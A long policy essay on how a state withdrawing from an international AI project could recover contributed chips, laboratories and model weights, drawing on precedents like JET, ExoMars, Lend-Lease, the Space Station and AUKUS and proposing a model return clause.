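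For a state leaving an AI body, the Commission's security argument may matter more than the money. The remaining members could likewise cite security to refuse to share training methods or new model weights, but the departing state's staff would keep what they already knew.

### The fusion machine at Culham

Britain had already owned the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor at Culham, near Oxford, for twenty years when it left the EU. JET is therefore not an example of a departing state keeping a shared European asset.

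In 1978, European governments set up a joint undertaking to build and run JET, at first for twelve years (EU Monitor, *Decision 1978/471*, 1978). They extended its life to the end of 1999, when ownership of the machine passed to the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) (Farrar, *Solar, so good, for UK fusion*, 1999). Two years later, the undertaking's liquidators shared its surplus funds among those who were members when it was wound up (Times Higher Education, *Final dissolution of Joint European Torus complete*, 2002).

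Britain got JET because the members closed the project together and the host took over what stood on its land. European scientists went on using JET, largely with Euratom's money. Before Brexit took effect, the UK Government announced a contract that secured JET's work and more than 500 jobs until the end of 2020, whatever happened in the negotiations.

JET ran its last experiments in December 2023, a few months after Britain decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme. Decommissioning should last until about 2040, according to World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*. UKAEA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* puts the cost at £769 million in present value, or £887 million undiscounted, with a one-in-five chance that it will exceed £1.1 billion. UKAEA expects the British government to pay, under assurances dating from 1986.

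Britain, as host, kept the land and the costs, but some of the scientific equipment has since gone abroad. UKAEA sent the first of JET's measuring instruments to Germany, and others will support fusion programmes in four countries, including Britain, according to UKAEA's *JET living on in fusion programmes across Europe*.

### Leaving Russian-led bodies

Unlike Britain and the EU, the Czech Republic had no common text with the two Soviet-era development banks it left. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five EU states announced plans to leave the International Investment Bank (IIB), then based in Budapest, and the International Bank for Economic Cooperation, based in Moscow. The Czech Republic gave notice in July and left in January 2023, after the minimum six months.

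The Czech Republic asked for at least its paid-in capital, €37.4 million from the IIB and €26.7 million from the other bank, according to the Czech Ministry of Finance's *The Czech Republic left the post-Soviet banks* (2023). While it still had a vote, it tried to settle the matter by requesting extraordinary meetings and submitting proposals, but only the other departing members supported it.

The IIB wanted to deduct €29.3 million for the Czech Republic's outstanding share of programmes to increase the bank's capital. That would have left €8.1 million, just over a fifth of the paid-in capital, payable over twenty years with no protection against inflation or default. At a 3% discount rate, the offer was worth about €6 million, or 16% of what the Czechs had asked for. Britain's instalments from the EIB were worth about 86% of its paid-in capital on the same basis.

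The finance minister, Zbyněk Stanjura, called the repayment schedule "completely unacceptable" and raised the possibility of arbitration. Meanwhile the IIB reallocated its shares. Its shareholder list for 30 January, three days after the Czech departure, gave Hungary 25.27% and Bulgaria 14.46% and did not include the Czech Republic, according to the IIB (2023).

Romania and Bulgaria had set their departures for June and August, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary remains the only European shareholder of the Russian spy bank*. In April 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on the IIB, Hungary also decided to leave, and the bank announced that it would move back to Russia. A former member that won an arbitration award would then have had to collect it from a sanctioned bank in Moscow.

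Unlike the IIB, the EIB had practical reasons to settle. It wanted Britain to keep backing old loans for years, and it depends on investors' confidence that its members honour their commitments. Stanjura tried to use similar pressure by warning that partners and rating agencies would notice how the Russian-led banks treated former members. But the war had already damaged the banks' standing with Western investors, so the threat was weaker.

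Poland, a founding member, the Czech Republic and Ukraine have also left the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956 at Dubna, north of Moscow, as a counterpart to CERN. The three countries no longer had to pay future dues, but the accelerators and the research reactor stayed in Dubna. Even with a good legal claim to a share of them, a former member would have needed Russia's cooperation to move anything. For an AI body, Dubna is the clearest example of the risk of putting most of the hardware in one member's territory, since the other members can't count on recovering any of it after a serious quarrel.

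### The Mars lander in Turin

ExoMars is a European project to look for signs of past life on Mars. The European Space Agency (ESA) built a rover, and Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, supplied the lander and the rocket. The mission was due to leave in September 2022. ESA ended the cooperation after the invasion of Ukraine. By then, the rover was ready for launch and the Russian lander, Kazachok, was at a factory in Turin.

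Russia was not a member of ESA, so this was not a withdrawal from an international body. But the two sides had pooled expensive hardware for a joint purpose, and each had kept a claim to its own. (The United States did something similar on a far larger scale in the Second World War, when it lent equipment to its allies under Lend-Lease.)

ESA had the advantage because the lander was in a member state. But only Russian specialists could remove the lander's European components, which included an onboard computer and a radar altimeter, according to *Long-delayed ExoMars mission still dreams of 2028 launch* (Collen, 2023). ESA expected the Russians in mid-January 2023, but they did not come, and ESA asked them to finish the work by the end of March.

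Each side now had something the other wanted, and they agreed on what the space journalist Leonard David described as a "mutual return plan". Roscosmos later announced that the lander was back in Russia, according to TASS's *Kazachok landing module of ExoMars-2022 mission returns to Russia*. Russia also got back its instruments from the rover. The lander apparently returned without its European components, which left it fit only for a museum, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *ESA, NASA revive ExoMars project*.

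Both sides therefore got their property back but lost the joint mission. ESA had to find a new lander, and in March 2025 Airbus won the contract, which is worth £150 million according to the UK Space Agency. NASA is supplying the launch, braking engines and heaters. The rover should leave no earlier than late 2028, six years after the launch date it was ready to meet.

Parts of an AI data centre could depend on each other in the same way. Suppose one member had supplied the chips, and another the networking equipment and the software that runs the chips. If the chip supplier left and took its chips, it might have to buy or build the rest before it could use them to train anything. The other member would have networking equipment and software but no chips. Both sides would then have a reason to negotiate an orderly return, though ExoMars suggests that this could take a couple of years, and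 the chips would lose value in the meantime.

### The American demand for the Panama Canal

The Panama Canal is the closest precedent for a government that wants back what an earlier one gave away by treaty. A 1903 treaty gave the United States permanent use, occupation and control of a strip of Panama, where it built the canal, which opened in 1914. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two new treaties. Under the Panama Canal Treaty, Panama would take over the canal at the end of 1999, without charge and free of debt. The Neutrality Treaty, which has no end date, commits Panama to keeping the canal open to ships of every country. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the required two-thirds.

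Sixty members of the House of Representatives sued over the transfer, arguing that the Constitution lets only Congress as a whole dispose of federal property. In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a treaty could also do so. On that reasoning, a President and two-thirds of the Senate could transfer a federal laboratory to an AI body without a vote in the House. A later Congress could not get the laboratory back by repealing the treaty's effect in American law, because the body would already own it.

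Neither canal treaty has a reversion term. The closest is a condition the Senate attached to the Neutrality Treaty. If the canal closes or something interferes with its operation, either country may take the steps it considers necessary to reopen it, including using military force in Panama. The Senate added that this gave the United States no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The condition would let the United States clear a blockage, but under Article V of the same treaty, only Panama may operate the canal after 1999.

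President Trump nonetheless demanded the canal in his inaugural address on 20 January 2025. He claimed that China was operating it and said "we're taking it back". A Panamanian public authority operates the canal, although a Hong Kong company, CK Hutchison, ran a port at each end. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, rejected the demand.

The best legal argument for the United States was that Chinese influence over the ports had broken the promise of neutrality. Even if a tribunal had agreed, it could have done little, since ending the Neutrality Treaty over a breach would not undo a transfer completed in 1999. The United States would also have lost its rights under the treaty by ending it, including quick passage for its warships.

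Through pressure, the United States gained influence around the canal that it could not have gained through the treaties, but it did not gain title to the canal or control of its operation. In February 2025 Panama announced that it would leave China's Belt and Road investment programme. In April it agreed to let American forces train for three years at sites under Panamanian control. CK Hutchison agreed in March to sell the ports to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock, but the sale ran into Chinese objections, and in January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court struck down CK Hutchison's concession.

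An American government that wanted machines that the AI body kept in another member's territory would face a similar choice between bargaining and coercion, but with much less time. The canal was still worth demanding 25 years after the handover, while most of the body's chips would be near the end of their working lives within one presidential term.

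## Which terms in a contribution agreement would secure a right of return?

A state that thinks a later government may want its contribution back can use the contribution agreement to keep ownership or to include a reversion term, which would return the asset to it, while the body still needs the asset. Russia got its Mars lander back from Italy partly because it had kept ownership. The United States had no such claim to the Panama Canal, because Carter's treaty handed the canal over without a reversion term.

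The table ranks six legal devices by how much each would give a state that withdrew. The entries describe the usual terms, most of which negotiators can change.

| Device | Owner in the meantime | What triggers return | Who pays | If the body alters the asset or passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan with title kept | The state | A date, or the state's demand | The body for upkeep; removal as agreed | The state can usually claim the thing itself, even from a later holder |
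| Lease or licence that ends on withdrawal | The state | Withdrawal | The body pays rent and hands the asset back in good order | The body must restore it, and any sublease ends too |
| Transfer with automatic reversion | The body, until the event | The event alone | The state collects at its own cost | The state takes it as it stands; an earlier sale may defeat the claim |
| Transfer with a right to demand return | The body, until the state uses the right | An event plus a demand | Often the state, for value and removal | The body owes compensation, but a buyer may keep the asset |
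| Option to buy back | The body, until the state pays | The state's choice, within a set period | The state, at the agreed price | The price may change; a sale can defeat the option unless the agreement bars it |
| Cash claim only | The body, for good | Withdrawal | The body | Only the sum can change |

### Keeping title

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states built the International Space Station under a 1998 treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces. Each partner owns, directly or through an agency, the modules and other elements it supplied, and keeps jurisdiction and control over them. A partner must notify the others before it transfers an element, and needs their agreement before selling one to a country or company outside the partnership.

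If an AI body copied this rule, American chips in a Japanese data centre would remain American property, and the body couldn't sell them or pledge them to a lender. Under the Space Station treaty, however, owning an element does not imply owning the data that comes from work on the station. Under a similar rule, the United States could own every rack in a data centre and still have no claim to the models the body had trained there.

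Each partner must also keep the elements it owns working and let the others use them in agreed shares. Under Article 28, a partner can leave on a year's notice, and the partners then try to agree on terms that keep the station running. Canada, which built the station's robotic arm, accepted a stricter rule. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian elements, and the United States must compensate Canada for any it takes over. An AI body that depended on one member's networking equipment would probably ask for the same terms, and that member would then leave with money instead of its equipment, even though it had kept title.

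### Leasing, as peacekeepers do

A lease also leaves title with the state, but it gives the body a right to keep the asset until the lease ends. Leaving the IAEA would not end Kazakhstan's lease of its warehouse to the agency, so a state that wants its site back when it withdraws has to make withdrawal one of the events that end the lease.

The United Nations has long borrowed equipment from governments and returned it. Governments that supply peacekeeping troops bring their own vehicles, generators and field hospitals, and the UN reimburses them for the use. The United Nations' *2014 COE Manual* (2014), which covers contingent-owned equipment, explains that the government also maintains the equipment under a "wet lease", while the UN takes over maintenance under a "dry lease". A state that expected to leave an AI body might prefer a wet lease, because its own engineers would know how to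 run the machines afterwards.

The UN's difficulties have mostly concerned worn-out equipment. According to the United Nations' *Disposal of COE* (2025), when the UN mission in Mali closed quickly, some governments were reluctant to let the UN dispose of their equipment on the spot, because the manual gave them none of the money from selling or scrapping it. That paper took up the idea of giving them the revenue. Another United Nations (2025) paper proposed a time limit for governments to have equipment that was beyond economical repair shipped home at the UN's expense. A third United Nations (2025) paper proposed that payment after a mission stops operating should depend on each item's condition just before that date.

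Contributors can also damage each other's property. Serbia's agreement with the UN for the force in Lebanon has an annex on liability when one country's troops use another's equipment, according to the law that ratified it, the Republic of Serbia's *Zakon o potvrđivanju Memoranduma o razumevanju* (2014). An AI lease would need similar rules. Some chips would fail over three years of continuous training runs, so the lease should settle in advance whether the body must replace them or may return them broken.

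### Giving with conditions

A state can transfer title to an asset and still provide for its return. Under automatic reversion, the state becomes the owner again when an agreed event occurs, without having to ask. Treaties can transfer title automatically, as when the IAEA owned the uranium for Jamaica's reactor for only an instant before title passed on. The state would own any machines held abroad after reversion, but would still need the body's cooperation to collect them.

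A right to demand return may suit buildings better than automatic reversion, because the contributing state may not want what comes back. Federal law lets the American government give surplus land to a state for a public park. The deed must provide that if the land stops being a park, it goes back to the government in its condition at that time, if the government chooses. This choice protects the government from suddenly owning a polluted site. A contributed laboratory could raise the same problem, as Britain found with the cost of dismantling the JET reactor.

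US nuclear export law provides an example of a right of return. All significant civil nuclear cooperation with another country requires an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). With few exceptions, an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must give the United States the right to require the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The right also covers plutonium and other special nuclear material that the country produced with them, under title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*.

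Section 123 reaches much further than the Space Station rule. If an AI contribution agreement copied it, an American claim to chips might extend to the models the body had trained on them. The other members would surely refuse, since they would also have contributed money, data and researchers to the models.

Like the American right under the IAEA supply agreement, the section 123 right arises only after misconduct. A right that arises on withdrawal would be harder to negotiate, because the state that benefits would also decide when it applied. Charging for the right is one way to make it more acceptable. The US agreement with India, for example, requires whichever side demands return to pay fair market value and removal costs first.

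Until the state uses its right of return, the body owns the asset and might sell it. The state would then have a claim against the body, but perhaps none against the buyer. An AI contribution agreement could prevent this by requiring the state's consent to any transfer, as American nuclear supply agreements do.

### Buying back, or taking money

A departing state with an option to buy back an asset must pay for it, as Britain paid for the Euratom inspectors' equipment. The option's value depends on how the agreement sets the price. In the worked example, the hardware in the United States has a book value of $1.25 billion. If chips were scarce and the machines would sell for $2.5 billion, an option at book value would save the United States $1.25 billion. If newer chips had cut the resale price to $0.6 billion, the United States would not use the option, and the other members would have lost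 nothing by granting it.

An option is also useful only if the state can pay to exercise it. A President who wanted to use it would need money from Congress, which might not have approved of the withdrawal. The option should therefore stay open long enough for Congress to appropriate the money.

A cash claim, as under INTELSAT's formula, makes the state one of the body's creditors and gives it no right to the asset.

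### What Lend-Lease promised and what came back

During the Second World War, the United States supplied its allies with about $50 billion of weapons, ships, food and machinery under the Lend-Lease programme. When the emergency ended, Article V of its 1942 agreement with the Soviet Union required the Soviet government to return everything useful to the United States that had not been "destroyed, lost or consumed". The American President alone would decide when the emergency had ended and what was useful.

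The return clause was about as strong on paper as one can be, since the ships remained American property and the Soviet Union had no say over what triggered their return. At the end of 1945 the Soviet Union held 585 American naval vessels, according to the naval history *Project Hula*. The US Navy wanted 480 of them back. Secretary of State George Marshall predicted in June 1947 that demanding all 480 would bring back "little or nothing", and the United States narrowed its effort to three icebreakers and 28 frigates.

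| Vessels | First American request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tankers and an old cargo ship | No formal demand | Returned in March 1948 |
| Three icebreakers | July 1946 | One returned in 1949, two in December 1951 |
| 28 frigates | January 1948 | 27 returned in late 1949; a storm had wrecked the other |
| Other naval craft | October 1948, for 186 of them | 89 vessels returned in 1955; 79 sunk in front of American witnesses in 1956 |

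Two memoranda by Willard Thorp, an Assistant Secretary of State, record the bargaining behind these results. Thorp (1949) reports in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that the Soviet government first offered to buy the icebreakers on credit and then to lease them. It offered to return the frigates as part of a general settlement, assuming that the United States needed them itself and would not pass them to other countries. Thorp replied that Article V had no such conditions.

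The United States was slow to take the steps the clause required of it. President Truman did not formally declare the emergency over until July 1948, almost three years after Japan's surrender, and the State Department made its first legally correct demand that October. It asked for 217 vessels and had received 30 of them by the end of 1951.

In September 1948 the State Department had also offered to sell the Soviet Union another 242 vessels as part of a prompt general settlement. No settlement followed, but the Soviet government treated the offer as a binding agreement. When the Navy changed its mind and wanted all the ships back, the State Department's *Statement of Specific Points at Issue* (1950) warned that demanding them would expose the United States to a charge of bad faith without recovering any of them.

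The United States still owned the merchant ships in Soviet hands and could try to seize them in friendly ports or on the high seas. Thorp's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1950) describes this as the country's only leverage, "admittedly weak". The two governments also had to negotiate where the icebreakers would be delivered. The Americans wanted them in San Francisco or Norfolk, since Article V required return to the United States, while the Soviet side proposed northern Japan and western Germany, according to a State Department record. The separate *Agreement on Dates and Procedures for Return of Three Icebreakers* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1949), signed that September, covered ports, a deed of delivery and the Soviet crews' journey home. The last two icebreakers still ended up at Bremerhaven, in Germany.

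The ships returned early were useful, and the Navy put 13 of the frigates into service in the Korean War. Those returned later were nearly worthless. In 1955 the Navy spent about $250,000 to recover 89 vessels, then sold them as scrap for $6,537. The United States waited almost five and a half years for the last icebreakers, longer than the four-year average life of an AI chip.

The United States also had a money claim under Lend-Lease, for civilian goods still in the Soviet Union when the war ended. The State Department valued them at $2.6 billion and asked for $1.3 billion, later reduced to $1 billion. The Soviet government raised its offer in steps from $170 million to $300 million by August 1951. The two sides did not settle until 1972, for $722 million according to Beaches of Normandy's *The secrets of Lend-Lease*.

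The United States did much better with silver. It had lent seven governments about 410 million troy ounces, mostly for coinage, and they promised to return the same quantity and quality within five years of the end of the national emergency, a deadline that fell in April 1957. By the end of 1958 they had returned about 90%, counting shipments the Mint had not yet tested, according to the White House's *Fortieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1959). The duty survived the partition of India in 1947, when India and Pakistan divided the debt.

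The silver terms had some advantages over Article V. Borrowers could return any silver of the right fineness, and silver does not lose its usefulness with age. The United States also kept the silver out of its general settlements, so a borrower couldn't easily trade it against another claim. But who the borrower was seems to have mattered more than the wording. According to Thorp, no other recipient had evaded its duty to return goods under similar agreements. An AI body whose members remained on good terms would probably honour even a modest return clause, while a hostile one might delay returning the chips until they were obsolete, however good the clause.

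### Outliving membership, and naming a forum

A right that arises on withdrawal takes effect just as the state stops being a member. If the right is in the charter, the body may argue that it belongs only to members, as the IAEA could about plutonium deposited by a former member. Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act has better wording, requiring the other country in a nuclear cooperation agreement to guarantee that safeguards will continue even if the agreement "is terminated or suspended for any reason". A return clause should likewise survive changes to the charter, because the remaining members could otherwise vote to remove it during the notice period.

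The clause also needs to name a tribunal, because otherwise the departing state might have nowhere to take its case. In April 1951 the United States proposed sending the dispute over money to three arbitrators. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the 1942 agreement had no provision for arbitration, according to the White House's *Thirty-Third Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1952). Thorp had earlier suggested exploring the World Court. A state could not bring a claim against an international body there, because only states can be parties to its cases. National courts would usually have to dismiss the claim too, since such bodies normally have immunity.

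### How AI treaty drafts treat a member that leaves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft on withdrawal, and it would take chips away from a departing state. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and monitor chips. The coalition would not pool assets, and chip owners could keep title to their machines while these were in monitored data centres.

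Under Article XV of the draft, a state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must move all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory into approved custody, or disable them permanently. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule covers machines the state bought with its own money. If the United States in the worked example left on these terms, it would lose the $5 billion of hardware at home and every sizeable private data centre in the country.

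Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, because one country racing towards superintelligence could lead others to follow. They also mention stronger barriers, such as kill switches that let each side shut off the other's chips, or placing key hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. One of the drafters has since admitted having little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, citing a lack of expertise in negotiating treaties, but expects few states would want to leave if outsiders could not obtain chips.

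Disputes would go to the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council could order a state that broke the rules to give up hardware. A state trying to recover its property from an international body would not want the remaining members as judges, though this arrangement might suit a treaty meant to stop a dangerous technology.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, also discusses a limit on training, and recommends making it easier to leave through a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction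 began could withdraw in time to respond. Finke notes that four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

The length of notice would matter a great deal for recovering chips. If the United States in the worked example gave notice on the third anniversary, the hardware on its soil would have a book value of about $0.83 billion at the end of Finke's four-month notice period and zero at the end of MIRI's twelve-month period.

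### A model clause

Suppose the negotiators in the worked example had kept the same contributions but arranged them differently. The United States buys the $5 billion of hardware on its own soil and lends it to the body. It pays its remaining $0.2 billion in cash towards the machines abroad. The contribution agreement could then include this clause:

1. The United States owns the equipment that Annex A lists by serial number. The Body holds it on loan and may use it for any purpose that the Charter allows.
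2. The Body shall keep the equipment identifiable and in working order. Without written consent from the United States, it shall not sell or pledge any item, or move it to another country. A replacement part belongs to the owner of the item that contains it.
3. The loan ends 120 days after the United States gives notice of withdrawal, or when the Body dissolves, if that is sooner. The Body shall then hand over the equipment, whether or not the parties have settled their accounts.
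4. If the Body cannot return an item, it shall supply an equivalent or pay what one would cost on the day of the notice. It owes nothing for ordinary wear.
5. The United States shall pay for removal, and for any improvement it keeps. If the Body is in breach of this agreement, the Body shall pay for removal.
6. This clause binds both parties after the United States leaves the Body and after any change to the Charter. Only a written agreement between them can alter it.
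7. Either party may take a dispute to three arbitrators. Each party names one within 14 days, and the President of the International Court of Justice names the third and any that a party fails to name. The arbitrators may order the Body to leave the equipment in place, and shall decide within 60 days. The Body waives its immunity from enforcement of their award.

The annex and the second paragraph override the IAEA's rule that a supplier cannot insist on separate storage. Under the third, the countdown starts when the state gives notice, so the machines would come back after 120 days even if the charter required a year's notice of withdrawal. The third paragraph also keeps return separate from any settlement of accounts, to prevent the linkage that delayed the Soviet ships. The clause does not cover model weights because they can be copied, which makes returning them a different problem.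 Contracts for confidential information usually let the holder either return or destroy it.

The loan makes a modest financial difference. When it ended, the United States would get back machines with a book value of about $0.84 billion. Under INTELSAT's formula, applied on the same day to the original arrangement, it would receive about $0.61 billion. Most of the gap arises because the loan would leave the body's debt of $0.5 billion with the other members, who might insist that the United States accept a share. The main benefit to a new government would be having working machines it could use at once.

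### Does easy return weaken the body?

The other members would have good reasons to object to this clause. The body would lose half its computing power within four months of receiving notice from the United States, perhaps in the middle of a training run. An American government could also use the threat of leaving to win votes. The other members would hesitate to give up their own programmes, as they would if members stored their chips at home.

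Without a clause securing a right of return, the United States might not contribute, or might break its promises instead of withdrawing lawfully. Finke argues that governments will probably prefer agreements they can plausibly leave, because their views of AI's risks and benefits change faster than their views in most areas of policy. Finke also argues that an agreement that leaves governments too little sovereignty is more likely to fail because they violate it. In 1959, the nuclear suppliers pledged uranium but kept it at home, which is consistent with this argument.

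The record doesn't fully support the reply, though. Members of ITER and INTELSAT joined on terms that would leave the reactor and the satellites with the organization. Governments do make contributions they can't recover, at least when they could bear the loss or expect income. They may be less willing to contribute chips on such terms, since a country without them could fall behind its rivals while it waited for new ones.

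A body could meet much of the objection by returning a state's property before the state's promises end. The IAEA's conditions on the plutonium it returns work this way. A charter could likewise let the United States take its chips home but forbid it to use them to train a model above the members' limit for, say, two years. The other members would lose computing power but would have time to replace it, and a new American government couldn't immediately use the returned chips to race ahead.

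If the others refused a loan even on those terms, the United States could instead seek an option to buy the hardware on its soil at market price. The purchase would give the others money for new machines, but it would cost the United States far more than a loan if chips were scarce.

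## How much of a lab, a model or a chip can be given back?

A state can use a loan clause to recover its chips, which can still be in working order but will be worth a fraction of what they cost. The body can return model weights and still have a copy. In the worked example, the United States never lost its own copy, so it may want the other members to stop using theirs. A state that takes back a laboratory recovers the land and buildings, but not most of the people who made it useful.

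### Making others stop using a model

Governments already have terms for sharing secrets that they cannot physically take back. The United States shares information about nuclear weapons with its allies under NATO's *Agreement for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information* (1964), which took effect in March 1965. The agreement ends only if every party consents or a new agreement replaces it, and even then each party must keep protecting the information it received. Recipients are supposed to destroy documents they no longer need, but the agreement gives the United States no right to demand return or destruction. It also has no rule for when a single party leaves.

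The United States can stop supplying information, because it decides what the allies need and whether sharing is an unreasonable risk to its defence. It may also specify which categories of people have access to what it supplies, so it could perhaps reduce the number of people who can read information it has already shared, without recovering any documents.

If an AI contribution agreement copied these terms, the other members would keep the American weights after the United States left. They would have to safeguard the weights but could probably go on running the model, since safeguarding is the only duty that clearly survives.

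A newer agreement does provide for return or destruction. Under the AUKUS partnership, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) sets the terms for sharing reactor technology. It took effect in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Any of the three countries can terminate the agreement on a year's notice. If one does so, or commits a material breach, each of the others may require the return or destruction of any information, material or equipment that it supplied.

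This right belongs to the countries that didn't end the agreement. If the United States ended it, Britain and Australia could make the Americans destroy British and Australian information, but the United States could not make them destroy American information unless one of them had broken the agreement.

If an AI contribution agreement used the same wording, the body could require the new government in the worked example to delete any models the body had shared with the United States, while the American weights stayed on the body's machines. A contributing state that may want to leave should therefore ask for a right to demand deletion whichever side ends the agreement.

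If nobody demands destruction of the information after an AUKUS termination, the recipients may keep it, but they must still protect it, use it only for the agreed purposes and keep it from other countries. The destruction clause is not among the provisions that continue to apply, so a careful government would make its demand before the notice year ended.

### Can anyone check a deletion?

Under the security annex to the 1964 *Agreement for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information*, recipients keep records of every secret document and, except in emergencies, may not copy one without American approval. They physically count the documents once a year and report any they cannot find. NATO inspectors visit at least once a year, and the United States receives their reports.

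These checks suit paper documents because people can count them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch technicians wipe a data centre, but that doesn't prove that nobody copied the model the year before.

Even an honest body might not know how many copies of a model's weights exist, because someone might have stolen one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the American research organization RAND that preventing well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

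Deletion would be more convincing if the body had only ever stored the weights in encrypted form. Destroying the key would then make every stored copy useless at once, and inspectors could track keys instead of files. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so an insider with enough access could have copied them while it was running.

Before handing over the model, the United States could also train it to give odd answers to a few secret prompts. It could later try those prompts on whatever the body released, to check whether the body was still using the model. This test would be useless if the body used the model only internally.

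Under AUKUS, the parties can settle disagreements only through consultation, so no tribunal could decide whether a party had destroyed its copies. An AI agreement could name arbitrators, but they would still have trouble finding proof.

A state unwilling to rely on the body's promise could keep the weights at home and let the body use the model over a network, much as the EFAI states plan to supply computing hours. The state would switch the service off when it left. But the body couldn't train the model further on its own machines, which may be the main reason it wanted the weights.

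### Who owns a model that the body trained further?

Three years after the contribution, the body would probably be using a descendant of the American model. Further training usually adjusts the contributed numbers, producing a new file of about the same size with most of the original's abilities. The body would therefore lose very little if it deleted only the original.

The AUKUS agreement applies its limits to whatever "results from or is derived from" the shared information. It also requires a recipient that makes an invention using another party's information to transfer title to that party. The recipient keeps a free, permanent licence for its own government's purposes and for the partners' mutual defence, and the third AUKUS country gets one too. The 1964 NATO agreement only requires an ally to make such inventions available to the United States for defence purposes without charge.

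Suppose the United States contributed a model that cost $1 billion to train, then paid its usual 52% of the $3 billion the body spent improving it. The United States would have paid $2.56 billion of the $4 billion total and, under a rule like the one in AUKUS, would own the whole improved model. The other members would have spent $1.44 billion on a model they could use only under licence. They would surely resist that, although the licence would be valuable to them. The AUKUS rules on intellectual property survive termination, so the United States would still own the model after withdrawing, and the body could lawfully go on using it.

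Under MacAskill's draft, by contrast, the body would own the models it develops. If the United States withdrew, it would have no title to them, no matter how much of the starting material was American.

Both sides could keep the trained model, unlike a chip, because copying weights costs almost nothing. Giving each side a copy might be the easiest settlement if they disagreed only about money. But MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling the most powerful AI, and Forethought's text of the draft treaty makes the release of a model's weights a major decision. If giving a copy to one government counts as a release, the United States could not approve it alone with its 52% of the votes.

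Negotiators could also keep the two contributions separate. Some training methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small extra file, which is useless without the original. If the contribution agreement required such a method, the body would lose the right to use the improved model when it lost the right to use the original. The body might object that these methods limit how far it can change the model.

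The American government may not own the weights it contributes. The starting model might come from one of the companies that MacAskill expects the project to hire, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The government could then promise the body only the rights the company had given it, and might need the company's consent to demand deletion.

### What protects weights without a clause?

If the contribution agreement had no terms on weights, the United States would have to rely on general law, and trade secret law fits best. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way, and World Trade Organization rules require members to provide this kind of protection. But a body that received the weights openly, without limits on their use, has not stolen anything. Trade secret law also generally allows reverse engineering,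 so it might not stop a company from training its own model on answers from the body's model. If the body lawfully published the weights, the protection would end.

Whether copyright protects a model's weights is contested. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. A developer could reply that people chose the data, the design and the training method. Even if a court accepted this, it would still have to decide whether a model with adjusted weights was a copy of the original. The body's immunity would also be an obstacle in national courts.

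A contract is more dependable, but it binds only those who sign it. A company that received the weights from the body would owe the United States nothing under the contribution agreement. The 1964 agreement deals with this by requiring parties to write its security duties into every classified contract. An AI agreement could similarly require the body to bind its contractors, and let the contributing state enforce those promises directly. Governments could also classify the weights, which would add criminal penalties for leaking them but restrict who could work on the model.

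### How fast a returned model loses value

A right to make others delete a model is worth most in its first year, because the same performance soon gets much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In their example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. That was much faster than the average fall, which Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts at about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

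The contributed model loses value because newer models can do the same work for less, though its own running costs don't fall at this rate. A year later, work that cost $1 million when the United States handed over the model would cost about $77,000 at Epoch's rate, or $200,000 if costs fell only five-fold.

Free alternatives also catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If the United States had to give a year's notice before it could demand deletion, the body could by then replace the model with one it had downloaded.

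These estimates concern general ability. A model trained on classified data could still reveal secrets long after its test scores had become ordinary, so a right to have it deleted is worth having even after three or five years.

### How fast a returned chip loses value

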